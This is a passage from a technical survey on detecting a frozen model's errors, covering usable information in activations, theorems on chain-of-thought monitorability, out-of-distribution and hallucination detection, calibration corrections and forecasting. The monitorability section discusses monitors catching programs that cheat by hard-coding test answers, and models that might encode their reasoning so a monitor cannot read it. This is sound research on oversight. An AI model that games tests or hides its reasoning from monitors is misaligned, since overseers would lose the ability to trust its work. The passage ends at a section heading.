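Activations are therefore valuable because the network has already done computation that a small probe could not do. They also tend to lose little of the input. The first layer of a language model uses a table to replace each piece of text with a list of numbers, and anyone with the table can reverse this. Later layers could in principle merge different inputs, and the activations at a single word may hold less information than those at all the words together. But the argument of Pimentel and colleagues requires only that different inputs don't produce exactly the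 same activations, and exact matches should be rare between such long lists of numbers. "Not encoded" therefore rarely means that the mutual information is zero.

Processing can raise usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, while mutual information stays the same. For example, suppose a frozen model always answers yes when asked whether the product of two nonzero numbers is positive. Each number is negative half of the time, independently of the other. The model is wrong whenever exactly one is negative, which is half of the time. The two signs determine every error, so they carry one bit of information about $Y$, the most possible.

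A linear probe on the two signs still does no better than guessing. Half of the answers are wrong when the first number is negative, and half are wrong when it is positive. The same is true of the second number, and a linear probe can only add the two signs' separate contributions. Its best prediction is therefore 50% for every question, which gives it zero usable information. If a layer of the network multiplies the two signs, a linear probe on the product finds every error. The usable information rises to one bit, although the mutual information was already one bit before the multiplication.

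A monitor often has the text already, so the relevant quantity is what the activations add to it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, the information that is usable beyond another variable. For a family of readers $\mathcal{V}$ it is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, R),$$

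the drop in the best achievable prediction loss when a reader who has $X$ also receives $R$. In the example this is one bit for linear probes, although $I(Y;R\mid X)$ is zero.

Xu and colleagues also point out that usable information depends on direction. Some functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse, and modern cryptography relies on them. Likewise, even if no two inputs produce the same activations, there could be no practical way to recover the input from them, in which case their uniqueness would be little help to an engineer.

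A more powerful probe might solve this problem, but it would need more labels. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from samples. The error typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, and it is larger for richer families of readers. A probe that could multiply signs would not need the network to multiply them. But if the input contained 100 signs, the probe would have 4,950 pairs to choose from, and with few labels an irrelevant pair might fit the errors by chance.

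### What reasoning text adds to the prompt

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model samples this text at random, so the prompt does not determine which approach the model will take. Unlike activations computed from the prompt, the text can therefore contain information that the prompt does not.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, bound how much this can help a monitor. In their notation $X$ is the prompt alone, $Z$ is the reasoning text and $O$ is the output. $Y$ is now a property of the output that the monitor has to predict, such as whether a program cheats by hard-coding the answers to its tests. They compare the most accurate possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with the most accurate one that reads only the prompt.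 The difference in accuracy, $\delta$, satisfies

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}.$$

The quantity $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ measures how much information the reasoning adds about the property once the prompt is known, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The gain in accuracy cannot be negative, because a monitor can always ignore the reasoning. The upper bound holds because reasoning that adds little information changes the probabilities of $Y$ only slightly on average, and a guess based on slightly different probabilities cannot be much more accurate. If the reasoning adds 0.02 nats, the gain is at most $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$, so a monitor that is 70% accurate from prompts alone could reach at most 90%.

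The bound is better for ruling out large gains than for predicting their size, because it can be far above the actual gain. Suppose that 10% of programs cheat, whatever the prompt, and that the reasoning mentions cheating in half of those cases and never when the program is honest. Without the reasoning, the best monitor labels every program honest and is right 90% of the time. With the reasoning, it is right 95% of the time, so $\delta$ is 0.05. The conditional mutual information $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is about 0.13 nats, which gives a bound of about 0.51. A tighter version of the argument gives $\sqrt{I(Y;Z\mid X)/2}$, or about 0.25, which is still five times the actual gain.

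Accuracy can also understate how much the reasoning helps. In the example, the monitor goes from catching no cheats to catching half of them, but its accuracy rises by only five percentage points. Reasoning can even be informative without changing accuracy. If a certain phrase raises the chance of cheating from 10% to 40%, the best guess is still that the program is honest, so $\delta$ is zero. Someone who could inspect only a few programs would still want to start with those whose reasoning contains the phrase.

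One might think that reasoning is bound to help whenever the model needs it to solve the task. Anwar and colleagues show that this is not enough, by splitting the information that the reasoning carries about the output:

$$I(O;Z\mid X) = I(Y;Z\mid X) + I(O;Z\mid X,Y).$$

A plan might fix a program's structure and variable names but not whether the program cheats. The left side is then large, but the first term on the right, the only one that helps the monitor, is zero.

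Their setup assumes that $Y$ depends only on the prompt and the output, so the reasoning adds no information for a reader with unlimited computing power who also has the output. The reasoning, like activations, then helps only by making $Y$ easier to compute. For example, reading in the reasoning that an answer is hard-coded is easier than finding that answer in 2,000 lines of code. The assumption fails for properties that the prompt and output do not determine, such as whether a false statement was a lie.

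Real monitors are less accurate than the best possible one, and Anwar and colleagues attribute the difference to two errors. They treat a monitor as if it first predicted the output from the reasoning and then judged that output. The *information gap* is the error in the prediction, and it is large if, for example, the model reasons in a code the monitor can't read. The *elicitation error* is the error in the judgment. A monitor might predict the exact program the model will write and still fail to classify it as cheating. If $\epsilon$ is the sum of the two errors, each measured as an average divergence between probability distributions, the real monitor's accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ of the best possible. If each error is 0.01 nats, this bound is again 0.2.

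Using a copy of the monitored model as the monitor removes the information gap, because the copy predicts outputs from the reasoning exactly as the model itself produces them. The copy can still have elicitation error, meaning that it evaluates those outputs badly. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate at present, because current language models have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. This is a judgment about today's models and does not follow from the theorem.

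### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Everything so far assumes a reader that knows, or can learn from labels, how its evidence relates to errors. Many monitors have no examples of failure, so they look for unfamiliar inputs instead, a task called *out-of-distribution detection*. A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" must be wrong about a fox, so flagging the fox catches an error. But a model can also answer an unusual question correctly, and it can be wrong about a familiar subject, as in the Chicago answer, which concerns one of the most familiar people in the training text.

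Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when a detector can learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone. They call detection learnable over a collection of situations if a single algorithm, given more and more training data, approaches the lowest error its class of rules allows in every situation in the collection. Detection is not learnable over the collection of all possible situations, except in trivial cases.

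The difficulty comes from inputs that could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose that blurred photographs, all equally uninformative, make up 20% of the familiar inputs and 20% of the unfamiliar ones. The detector should clear these photographs if 1% of later inputs are unfamiliar, but flag them if 99% are. The training data contains only familiar inputs and is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both. A detector that only ranks inputs does not need to know the proportion, but it still fails in general because different kinds of unfamiliar input require different rankings.

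The impossibility holds even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for classes of rules with limited capacity, which normally include neural networks of a fixed size. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the result to detectors of any kind, even if the number of examples they need can vary between situations without a common limit. However many training examples there are, the gaps between them could contain either familiar or unfamiliar inputs.

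Garov and Chaudhuri also identify assumptions that make detection learnable. If every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, a detector can accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum size, an engineer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Detection is also learnable if the two kinds of input have sufficiently smooth probability densities and do not overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work as well as they do because real data and the usual benchmarks have properties like these.

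The distance need not be a distance between raw inputs. Many detectors compare activations, since a network may put a fox far from every cat and dog even where the pixels are similar. This works only if the network has kept the difference that matters, and Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, describe conditions under which it has not. They take an input made of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a training task $y_1$ that depends only on $x_1$. They then consider a representation $z$ that keeps everything the task needs and minimizes

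$$I(x_1,x_2;z) - \beta\, I(z;y_1),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much usefulness for the task counts against compactness. For such a representation, $I(x_2;z) = 0$. Any trace of $x_2$ would increase the first term without making $z$ more useful for the task, so a representation without the trace would score better.

Yang and colleagues call this *label blindness*. They give the example of a network, trained on unlabelled images, whose features respond only weakly to eyebrows and mouths. A detector that uses those features cannot flag an unfamiliar facial expression. Choosing which expressions to include in training does not help, because that choice provides no information about the independent part of the image that the network's task depends on. Labelled errors would not help either if the detector received only $z$.

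In practice the independence is seldom exact. When what the detector sees carries some information about the label, Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate. If two labels are equally likely, the detector needs one bit of information to label every case correctly. With 0.1 bits, it must be wrong at least about 32% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Label blindness is a rare case in which "not encoded" does mean zero mutual information, but it depends on the assumption that training discards whatever the task does not need. Yang and colleagues hold that this assumption applies generally to deep networks. The assumption conflicts, at least for early layers, with the argument that different inputs do not produce identical activations. The vision-language models that Fedzechkina and colleagues examined also kept colours and object counts that the question did not require, but those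 models had learned from much more than that one question, so they are not a clear counterexample. The theorem is most plausible for the late layers of a network trained on a narrow task.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this blindness because they usually take the unfamiliar images from a different dataset, so those images differ from the familiar ones in many ways unrelated to the label. Yang and colleagues propose a harder test that randomly divides the classes of a single dataset into familiar and unfamiliar ones. They report that existing detectors built without labels fail this test when the conditions in their theory hold.

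### Learning from true statements alone

False statements pose a similar problem for a detector that has seen only true ones. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in an idealized setting. The detector has a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. It can check whether a statement is true in any of these worlds, but not which world is the actual one. It receives true statements from the actual world one at a time, in any order, and eventually receives every one. It can also check whether the model would produce a given statement. From this information, it must judge whether the model ever produces a false statement, called a *hallucination*.

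Suppose the statements are about which numbered tickets are valid. Either only the tickets from 1 up to some limit are valid, or there is no limit. The model asserts that every ticket is valid. The detector receives tickets 1 to 50 repeatedly. It must eventually conclude that the limit is 50 and that the model hallucinates, because otherwise it would be wrong forever if the limit were 50. Then ticket 51 appears. After enough repetitions, the detector must draw the same conclusion about 51, and so on. If there is no limit, the model was right all along, and such a sequence produces endless false alarms.

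The general theorem states that detection from true statements is possible exactly when a learner could eventually identify the actual world from them. The harder half of the proof turns a detector into such a learner. The learner discards every candidate world that lacks a statement it has seen. It then runs the detector on each remaining world as if that world were a model's output, which eventually eliminates those containing statements that are false in the actual world.

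Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that identification is possible exactly when every world on the list has a finite set of telltale statements that no smaller world on the list contains in full. The world without a ticket limit has no telltale set, because any finite set of tickets also fits some limit. Karbasi and colleagues regard the condition as very restrictive and conclude that detection from true statements alone is typically impossible. One of their examples is mistaken, though this does not affect the theorem. They state that detection is impossible when the possible worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. It is possible in this case, because the number $i$ is by itself a telltale for the multiples of $i$, and a detector can go by the smallest number it has seen so far.

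If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every list of worlds. The detector checks whether the model would produce each false statement and reports hallucinations as soon as it finds one that the model would produce, so a single invalid ticket is enough in the example.

"Possible" here means only that after some finite number of statements, the detector's verdict is right and stays right. Nobody can tell when that point has come, there is no bound on how long it takes, and the detector may use any amount of computation. The procedure does not generalize from its examples. Until somebody labels a false statement that the model would make, the procedure reports that the model does not hallucinate. Its verdict is about the model as a whole, so a user can't learn from it which answers to distrust.

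Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a reliable detector needs, how much computation it takes and what happens when some labels are wrong. They describe labelled errors as fundamentally necessary for detection. The theorem supports this for a detector that has to work in any world on a rich list. If there is good reason to rule out most of those worlds, a detector may not need labelled errors.

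### Telling ignorance from chance

Even with plenty of labels, a detector may be unable to tell why a model is unsure. A model that gives a coin a 50% chance of heads may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to distinguish coins that always land heads from coins that always land tails. Someone who could tell the coins apart could predict the toss only in the second case. If each coin is tossed once, half of the tosses are heads in both cases. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) starts from this example and credits Barber (2020) with the general result that, without further assumptions, a dataset with one answer per question cannot show how close a model's probabilities are to the true ones. The theorem about calibrators that never merge scores relies on the same pair of cases.

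A second toss of each coin separates them. Two tosses of a fair coin agree half of the time, and two tosses of a fixed coin always agree. In general, let $p$ be the model's probability for a yes-or-no question, $Q$ the true probability given the input, and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ two independent answers to the same question, coded as 0 or 1. Then

$$E[(Y_1-p)(Y_2-p)] = E[(Q-p)^2].$$

For any input, the two factors are independent and each has mean $Q-p$, so their product has mean $(Q-p)^2$. With $p = 0.5$, this is zero for the fair coins and 0.25 for the fixed ones. If the question is whether a model's answer is right, the right-hand side is the sum of miscalibration and grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues could only bound grouping loss from below, but paired answers allow a direct estimate of the sum.

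Johnson and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for a frozen model. It holds for any fixed yes-or-no predictor, however badly calibrated, given a held-out set of questions with two answers each. In the simplest case, if the average squared difference between the model's probability and the true one, $(Q-p)^2$, is at most 0.0025, then the two are within $\sqrt{0.0025/0.05}$, or about 0.22, of each other for at least 95% of questions. This margin is wide for a typical error of 0.05, and the guarantee does not identify the other 5% of questions. With a separate estimate of the error for each question, the method gives narrower margins where that estimate is small.

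They also train new models to predict two answers to a question, letting them see the first before predicting the second. If a model knows that a coin is fair, seeing one toss doesn't change its prediction for the next. But if the coin has either two heads or two tails and the model can't tell which, seeing heads raises its probability of a second heads from 50% to 100%. When seeing another answer improves a calibrated model's prediction, the model was missing something about the question.

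A model can even learn from paired answers that its input lacks a relevant fact. In one of Johnson and colleagues' tasks, a model learns routes across a frozen lake from experts who know where the ice is unsafe, but it can see the unsafe patch only half of the time. Two experts avoid the same patch, so one expert's route helps predict the other's even when the patch is hidden from the model. The model can therefore learn that it doesn't know where the patch is, and the decoding method then rejects routes that might be unsafe.

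The method requires two independent answers to the same question. Two doctors can each diagnose the same patient, but there can't be two independent answers to whether the patient recovers, because that happens only once. This problem does not arise for a question with one settled answer, such as Obama's birthplace, because any uncertainty about it is due to ignorance.

### The theorems by assumption

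These results are consistent with one another because they make different assumptions about the reader's inputs, labels and computing power.

| Result | What the reader sees | Labels | Computation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and input | Input, activations and weights | Complete knowledge of how inputs relate to errors | Unlimited | Activations add nothing to the input |
| Usable information (Xu and colleagues) | Input or activations | Enough to fit the chosen readers | A fixed family of readers | Earlier processing can add a great deal |
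| Reasoning text (Anwar and colleagues) | Prompt and reasoning | Complete knowledge of how they relate to the output | Unlimited | Accuracy gain of at most $\sqrt{2I(Y;Z\mid X)}$ |
| Label blindness (Yang and colleagues) | A fully compressed representation | Any | Unlimited | No detection of what training discarded |
| Unfamiliar inputs (Garov and Chaudhuri) | Inputs | Familiar examples only | Unlimited | Impossible in general, possible if unfamiliar inputs are far away |
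| False statements (Karbasi and colleagues) | Statements and the model's outputs | True examples only | Unlimited | Possible for few collections, and for all once false examples are added |
| Ignorance and chance (Johnson and colleagues) | Inputs and the model's probabilities | One answer per question | Unlimited | Impossible in general, possible on average with two answers |

The remedy depends on which assumption causes the failure. If what the monitor reads lacks the evidence, as in label blindness, more labels or a larger monitor won't help, and the engineer has to give it the raw input or some other source. A detector trained only on true statements needs false ones too, and using a larger network won't remove that need. The linear probe on the two signs fails even with all the evidence and unlimited labels, so the engineer has to use a more powerful probe or activations in which the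 network has already multiplied the signs.

The most common kind of error probe is trained on the activations of a broadly trained model, using answers already marked right or wrong, and then predicts whether new answers to similar questions are right. None of the impossibility results rules out such a probe, but the theorems do not guarantee that it will work either. Whether it works depends on how much usable information about errors the activations of real models contain, which can only be found by measuring them.

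## Tests of score correction on fixed classifiers and forecasting models

In 2022, Perez-Lebel and colleagues made an early measurement of this kind by estimating the grouping loss of widely used networks. They computed a lower bound on the loss by comparing accuracy across regions of cases with nearly the same confidence. A decision tree defines the regions by applying a series of thresholds to the activations in the network's penultimate layer. They fitted the tree on half of the cases and measured accuracy on the other half, because a tree can always find some split that separates right from wrong answers in the cases it was fitted on.

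Two corrections keep the estimate from being too high. The first accounts for chance differences between regions. If two regions of 30 images each have a true accuracy of 70%, their measured accuracies will still differ, and the apparent grouping loss will average about 0.0035, a third of the loss from a real split between 60% and 80%. The second accounts for differences in score within a bin. Images scored 0.72 and 0.78 may share a bin, so a difference in accuracy that their scores already reflect would count as grouping loss. On simulated data with a known grouping loss, the corrected estimate was slightly below the true value when the regions were small enough, while the uncorrected estimate was far too high.

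Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K and tested on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 pictures of the same kinds of object in other forms, such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on these pictures. For one of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, isotonic regression corrected the average confidence at each score, but the network remained strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. The same networks had little or no measurable grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In a language model that sorted questions by topic, the researchers detected grouping loss on five topics absent from its fine-tuning data but not on the five that were present.

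These were activations-only failures, since the tree found the regions in the network's penultimate layer. After looking at the images, Perez-Lebel and colleagues thought the regions differed in how realistic the pictures were, or in whether they showed, for example, a toy or a tattoo. The penultimate layer still contained this information, but the network's confidence did not reflect it properly. A low estimate is harder to interpret, because the layer may have lost the information a tree would need to separate photographs from drawings.

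There was almost no grouping loss on ordinary photographs, so a corrector fitted in advance on those alone would have had little to learn. To correct the scores on paintings and tattoos, an engineer would have needed labelled examples of them.

### Local correction in language models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, went on to correct such differences in twelve language models. They estimate a *miscalibration field*,

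$$\delta(x) = E[Y - S \mid X = x],$$

which is the true chance of a right answer to input $x$ minus the stated confidence. It is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident. A single answer says little about $\delta$, because the outcome is only ever 0 or 1, so the estimate has to average over similar inputs.

Deciding which inputs count as similar is difficult. If a neighbourhood mixes overconfident and underconfident cases, their errors cancel and the average is near zero. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small network to map the frozen model's final-layer activations at the end of the prompt to a point in a new space. Training maximises the squared local averages of $Y-S$, which pushes overconfident and underconfident cases apart. This objective alone would isolate every case and reproduce the noise in its label, so they add a penalty for neighbourhoods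 that are too small.

They first tested the method on artificial data with three clusters of inputs. Answers with a stated confidence of 50% were right 73% of the time in one cluster and 27% of the time in another. In the third, the confidence was correct. The errors cancelled overall, so a plot of accuracy against confidence looked nearly perfect. The method was given no information about the clusters, but its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field.

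The language models came from four families, had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, and had not been trained to follow instructions. Three of the four benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, including medical exam questions. The fourth asks which of two replies a person preferred. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, calibration error in the worse of the two discovered regions was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. These regions contained 41% of the test cases on average.

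Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration on the test set as a whole. Their effect was less consistent within the discovered regions, and they often worsened calibration for cases that had been well calibrated. This is expected, because both methods apply the same correction to equal scores. The local correction reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions without making the well-calibrated cases worse.

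The advantage over isotonic regression was largest where the estimated field varied most between inputs. In some combinations the model was overconfident by a similar amount nearly everywhere, so a local correction added little. This suggests that correction within groups, as in multicalibration, is most worth the labels it needs when miscalibration varies between inputs. The datasets in this study had from about 12,000 to 193,000 cases, with 80% used for training. A few hundred labels would be enough to fit a temperature, but estimating a field from so few would be difficult.

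The comparison somewhat favours the local method, because the regions used for scoring came from that method's own estimates. The miscalibration in those regions was real, since the test labels were new, but regions chosen by an independent rule might have shown a smaller advantage. A local correction can also reorder cases, which could raise the AUROC, but lower calibration error does not establish that it did.

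As with the vision networks, the corrector got its information from the frozen model's activations, but it needed labels to use that information. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar averaged over neighbours in the original activations, without training a new space, they mostly recovered the models' general overconfidence and missed the separate regions.

### Weather forecasts

Meteorologists have the longest record of correcting the output of unchanged models. Since the 1970s they have used *model output statistics*, which fits a regression from a model's past forecasts to the weather that followed. If a model is two degrees too warm in a certain valley every January, the fitted regression subtracts two degrees. Forecasters get a label for every forecast by waiting to see the weather, and weather services can run a current model on past dates to produce *hindcasts*, which give them decades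 of examples.

*Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) applies a modern correction method, *probabilistic bias correction*, to forecasts three and four weeks ahead, where even the best models are barely better than historical averages. The method starts from the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which simulates the same weeks 51 or 101 times from slightly different starting conditions. The share of simulations below a threshold gives the probability that the weather will fall below it. The thresholds divide the past 20 years of weather at each place and time of year into five equally common ranges, such as from the driest fifth to the wettest. The training data are earlier forecasts, 20 years of hindcasts and a global record of observed weather.

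They measure success with the *ranked probability skill score*,

$$\text{RPSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss of the forecast}}{\text{loss of climatology}},$$

where climatology is the forecast that gives each fifth a 20% chance. The loss adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities of falling below each threshold, so it is a sum of Brier scores. If all five ranges occur equally often, climatology has an average loss of 0.80, and a forecast with a skill of 0.10 has one of 0.72. A negative skill means that the historical averages would have been better.

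ECMWF already corrects its forecasts by comparing them with the range of the model's hindcasts instead of the range of observed weather. The table gives the skill after this standard correction and the further gain from the new method. It also covers PoET, a neural network that had already corrected the ECMWF ensemble.

| Forecast being corrected | Rain and snow | Temperature | Air pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
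| ECMWF after its standard correction, 2016–2024 | Near zero, became positive | 0.07–0.10, up 26–37% | 0.06–0.11, up 16–32% |
| PoET, 2024 | 0.03–0.04, up 68–98% | 0.16–0.19, up 5–7% | 0.08–0.10, up 15–23% |

The method also doubled the average skill of ECMWF's own AI model in 2025, from 0.03. The percentage gains are large partly because the starting values are so small. PoET's skill for rain and snow nearly doubled but stayed below 0.08. Still, the gains are unlikely to come from tuning on the test data. In autumn 2025, Guan and colleagues entered a combination of their corrected forecasts in a competition that required forecasts to be submitted before the weather happened. The combination came first for every variable in both weeks, against 34 teams and six national and international forecasting centres.

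It is hard to tell how much of the gain is recalibration. The method averages two correctors. One, Debias++, adds the mean past error for the same place, time of year and threshold. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance of a dry week. If its past forecasts for that place and season averaged 25%, but dry weeks occurred 35% of the time, Debias++ raises the probability to 40%. This is recalibration within groups, and it uses no information about this year's weather beyond what the forecast already contains.

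The other corrector, Persistence++, is a regression with four inputs: the model's forecast, the historical frequency, and the observed averages for the latest complete week and an earlier one. A weather model starts from the state of the atmosphere at launch. ECMWF's AI model, for example, receives two states one day apart. The weekly averages therefore give the corrector information that the base model did not receive in that form, although the starting state reflects some of it.

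Each corrector alone improved on the raw ECMWF forecasts for every variable and both weeks. Debias++ improved on ECMWF's standard correction by less than Persistence++ did, and Persistence++ was significantly better than the standard correction in every case except air pressure in week four. Persistence++ also improved PoET's forecasts of rain and snow more than Debias++ did, which Guan and colleagues attribute to the recent observations. That is plausible, but the Persistence++ regression also fits a new weight for the model's forecast and adds the historical frequency, and either change could improve the skill without any recent observation. Isolating the contribution of the observations would require fitting the same regression without the two recent weeks.

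Guan and colleagues also found that a standard correction can make forecasts worse. They scored forecasts of extreme rainfall around more than 2,400 recorded floods. The raw ECMWF ensemble had a skill of 0.04 to 0.06, and the standard correction reduced it to nearly zero. The new method improved on the raw skill by 76% to 92%. A correction that helps with average temperature can evidently remove most of the useful signal about the rare events a failure detector has to find.

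### Errors that depend on earlier errors

Weather correctors can exploit errors that recur every year at the same place. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined what correctors could exploit in the errors of other frozen forecasters. They began with a simple linear model on five benchmark datasets, four from electricity transformers and one of weather measurements. In every run on every dataset, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that successive errors were independent, but the dependence was strong only for the weather data.

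Kim and colleagues next tested whether the model's error could be predicted from its input. They summarized each stretch of recent data by statistics of its trend and seasonal pattern, and used a regression to predict the average error of the forecast made from it. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, which is 0 for always predicting the mean of these errors and 1 for perfect prediction. Across the five datasets, $R^2$ ranged from −0.82 to −0.15, so the regression did worse than always predicting the mean.

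A popular design computes a short list of numbers from the input and uses them to adjust how the corrector behaves. To find the most that such a list could contribute, Kim and colleagues optimized eight numbers for each forecast against that forecast's own outcome, which no real system could do. They had decided beforehand to abandon the design unless it improved the corrector by more than 5% on at least two datasets. After 50 optimization steps, the best improvement was 3.8%.

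That limit depends on the 50 steps. With 2,000 steps, the improvement reached 22% on one dataset and passed 5% on two others, but only with extreme values fitted to the known answer. A real controller with only the summaries could hardly have found such values in advance, because the summaries did not predict the errors. The test does not cover correctors that use the whole stretch of data, which may do better.

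The remaining source is the record of past errors. Kim and colleagues combined three forecasts: the frozen model's own, one from a corrector fitted once, and one from a corrector that keeps learning as outcomes arrive. After each batch of outcomes, they multiplied each forecast's weight $w$ by $e^{-0.1\ell}$, where $\ell$ is that forecast's recent loss on a standard scale, and then rescaled the weights to sum to one. If only two forecasts started with equal weights and had steady losses of 1.0 and 1.5, the worse one would have less than 1% of the weight after 100 updates.

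Single correctors were unreliable. One improved the linear model by 7.5% on a transformer dataset but made it 5.2% worse on the weather data. Combining correctors was much safer. Across seven datasets and four frozen models, the combination's error ranged from 11.5% lower than the frozen model's to 0.15% higher. The theory behind the weights doesn't guarantee that 0.15% ceiling, because it only limits accumulated loss over a long series. The figure also applies only to series that met conditions on length and on how fast the correctors change. Kim and colleagues drew these conditions from cases where the method had failed.

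The combination uses something close to an input-only failure. In the main experiments, the frozen model takes in 384 past values and forecasts the next 96. The latest forecast whose error is fully known was made 96 steps earlier. Reconstructing that error takes 480 past values, 384 of which are in the model's current input. The added component keeps a record of the model's recent errors, which the model itself never computes.

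### Separating recalibration from new information

When an engineer adds an input to a fixed forecast and refits, the loss may fall because the input is informative or merely because refitting recalibrated the forecast. A different arrangement of the Brier score helps to tell these apart:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the miscalibration term from before, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the observed frequency at each forecast value differs from the overall frequency, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. In the earlier example of 200 answers about capitals and opening hours, uncertainty is 0.16. Recalibrating to 0.80 lowers reliability from 0.0225 to zero and leaves resolution at zero. The corrector that uses the topic lowers reliability to zero too, and it also raises resolution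 to 0.0225. Higher resolution means lower grouping loss, since the irreducible part stays the same.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, predicted whether the price in the Australian electricity market would jump above 600 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour within the next hour or day. A numerical model supplied a first probability from prices, demand and the market operator's short-term forecasts. A second model adjusted this fixed output using facts that a language model had extracted from the operator's written notices about outages and reserves. One control made the same form of adjustment without text, and another used facts extracted by simple rules.

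Over about 365,000 forecasts from 2022 to 2024, adding the notices did not help at one hour. The AUROC stayed at 0.941, and the Brier score was 0.66% worse. At 24 hours, the version with the language model's facts had a Brier score 1.65% lower than the control without text. Its resolution was higher (0.0177 against 0.0158) and its reliability was slightly worse, so by this measure the gain came from new information rather than recalibration.

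Even so, the information may not have come from the language model's reading of the notices. The simple rules did almost as well, with a gain of 1.47%. The adjustment also used the hour, the region and the spare generating capacity, and the version with text was more complex than the control, with 8 to 16 decision trees compared with one. It still shifted the forecasts during two weeks when no notice was visible. Higher resolution shows that a corrector separates cases better, but identifying the input responsible requires an equally complex control that lacks only that input.

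Lin and colleagues then ran a final test on data from 15 August to 17 October 2026. They fixed the models, hypotheses and some of the wording of the conclusions before opening these data. One rule required them to attribute the gain mainly to recalibration if reliability improved more than resolution. The 24-hour gain was 0.37%, with a 95% interval from −9.74% to 1.39%, and the rule applied. But the period contained only five price jumps, on three days, and a later check found that the data could not clearly separate reliability from resolution. Price jumps preceded by a warning are rare, as are serious model failures, so even 30,720 forecasts provide evidence mostly about quiet days.

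The researchers kept the fixed protocol on their own computers without registering it publicly, amended it 44 times, and added the 24-hour hypothesis after seeing a favourable result in the earlier data. They disclose all of this, and because the outcome was inconclusive, there is little reason to suspect that these choices biased it in the method's favour.

### The outcomes that correctors learn from

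All of these correctors learned from recorded outcomes, such as the category of a picture, the official answer to an exam question, or the rainfall in a certain week. The tests show that a corrector can add predictive skill on such outcomes, but they provide no evidence that it would detect behaviour nobody had labelled. Suppose a language model picks the right treatment in a medical exam question but supports it with an invented reference. The exam's answer key marks this answer as correct, so a corrector trained on the key will raise the confidence of similar answers.

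Kim and colleagues tested a milder case, in which the recorded outcomes are only somewhat wrong. They corrected the day-ahead electricity demand forecasts that network operators publish for seven European zones. The operators first release a provisional figure for actual demand and settle on a final one months later. A weighted combination of correctors trained on the provisional figures improved the forecasts in all seven zones when judged by those figures, but in only four when judged by the final ones. The correctors had all learned the bias in the provisional data, and reweighting forecasts that share a bias cannot remove it. Training on the final figures restored the improvement in all seven zones, even when those figures arrived thirty days late.

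## Tests of whether a model's own signals mark its errors

An error probe for a language model also learns from recorded outcomes, in this case whether the frozen model's answers were right or wrong. In the standard experiment, researchers grade several thousand of the model's answers against the official ones, fit a probe to the activations from those answers, and measure its AUROC on held-out questions. A score well above 0.5 shows that the activations contain usable information about the errors, though it may only be information about which kinds of question the model gets wrong.

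An early example is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic. In one experiment, a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was correct, called P(True). In another, the researchers trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. Both methods worked fairly well. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint, as it should if it tracks whether the model can answer. On new kinds of task, P(IK) lost some of its accuracy and was poorly calibrated.

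Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, without changing the language model. Some statements came from the researchers and some from the model. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that they trained the classifier on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, to keep it from learning only the subject matter. However, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier's accuracy fell to chance when later researchers negated the test sentences. The classifier may have learned to recognize something like "true and contains no negation".

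### Where in the answer the signal is

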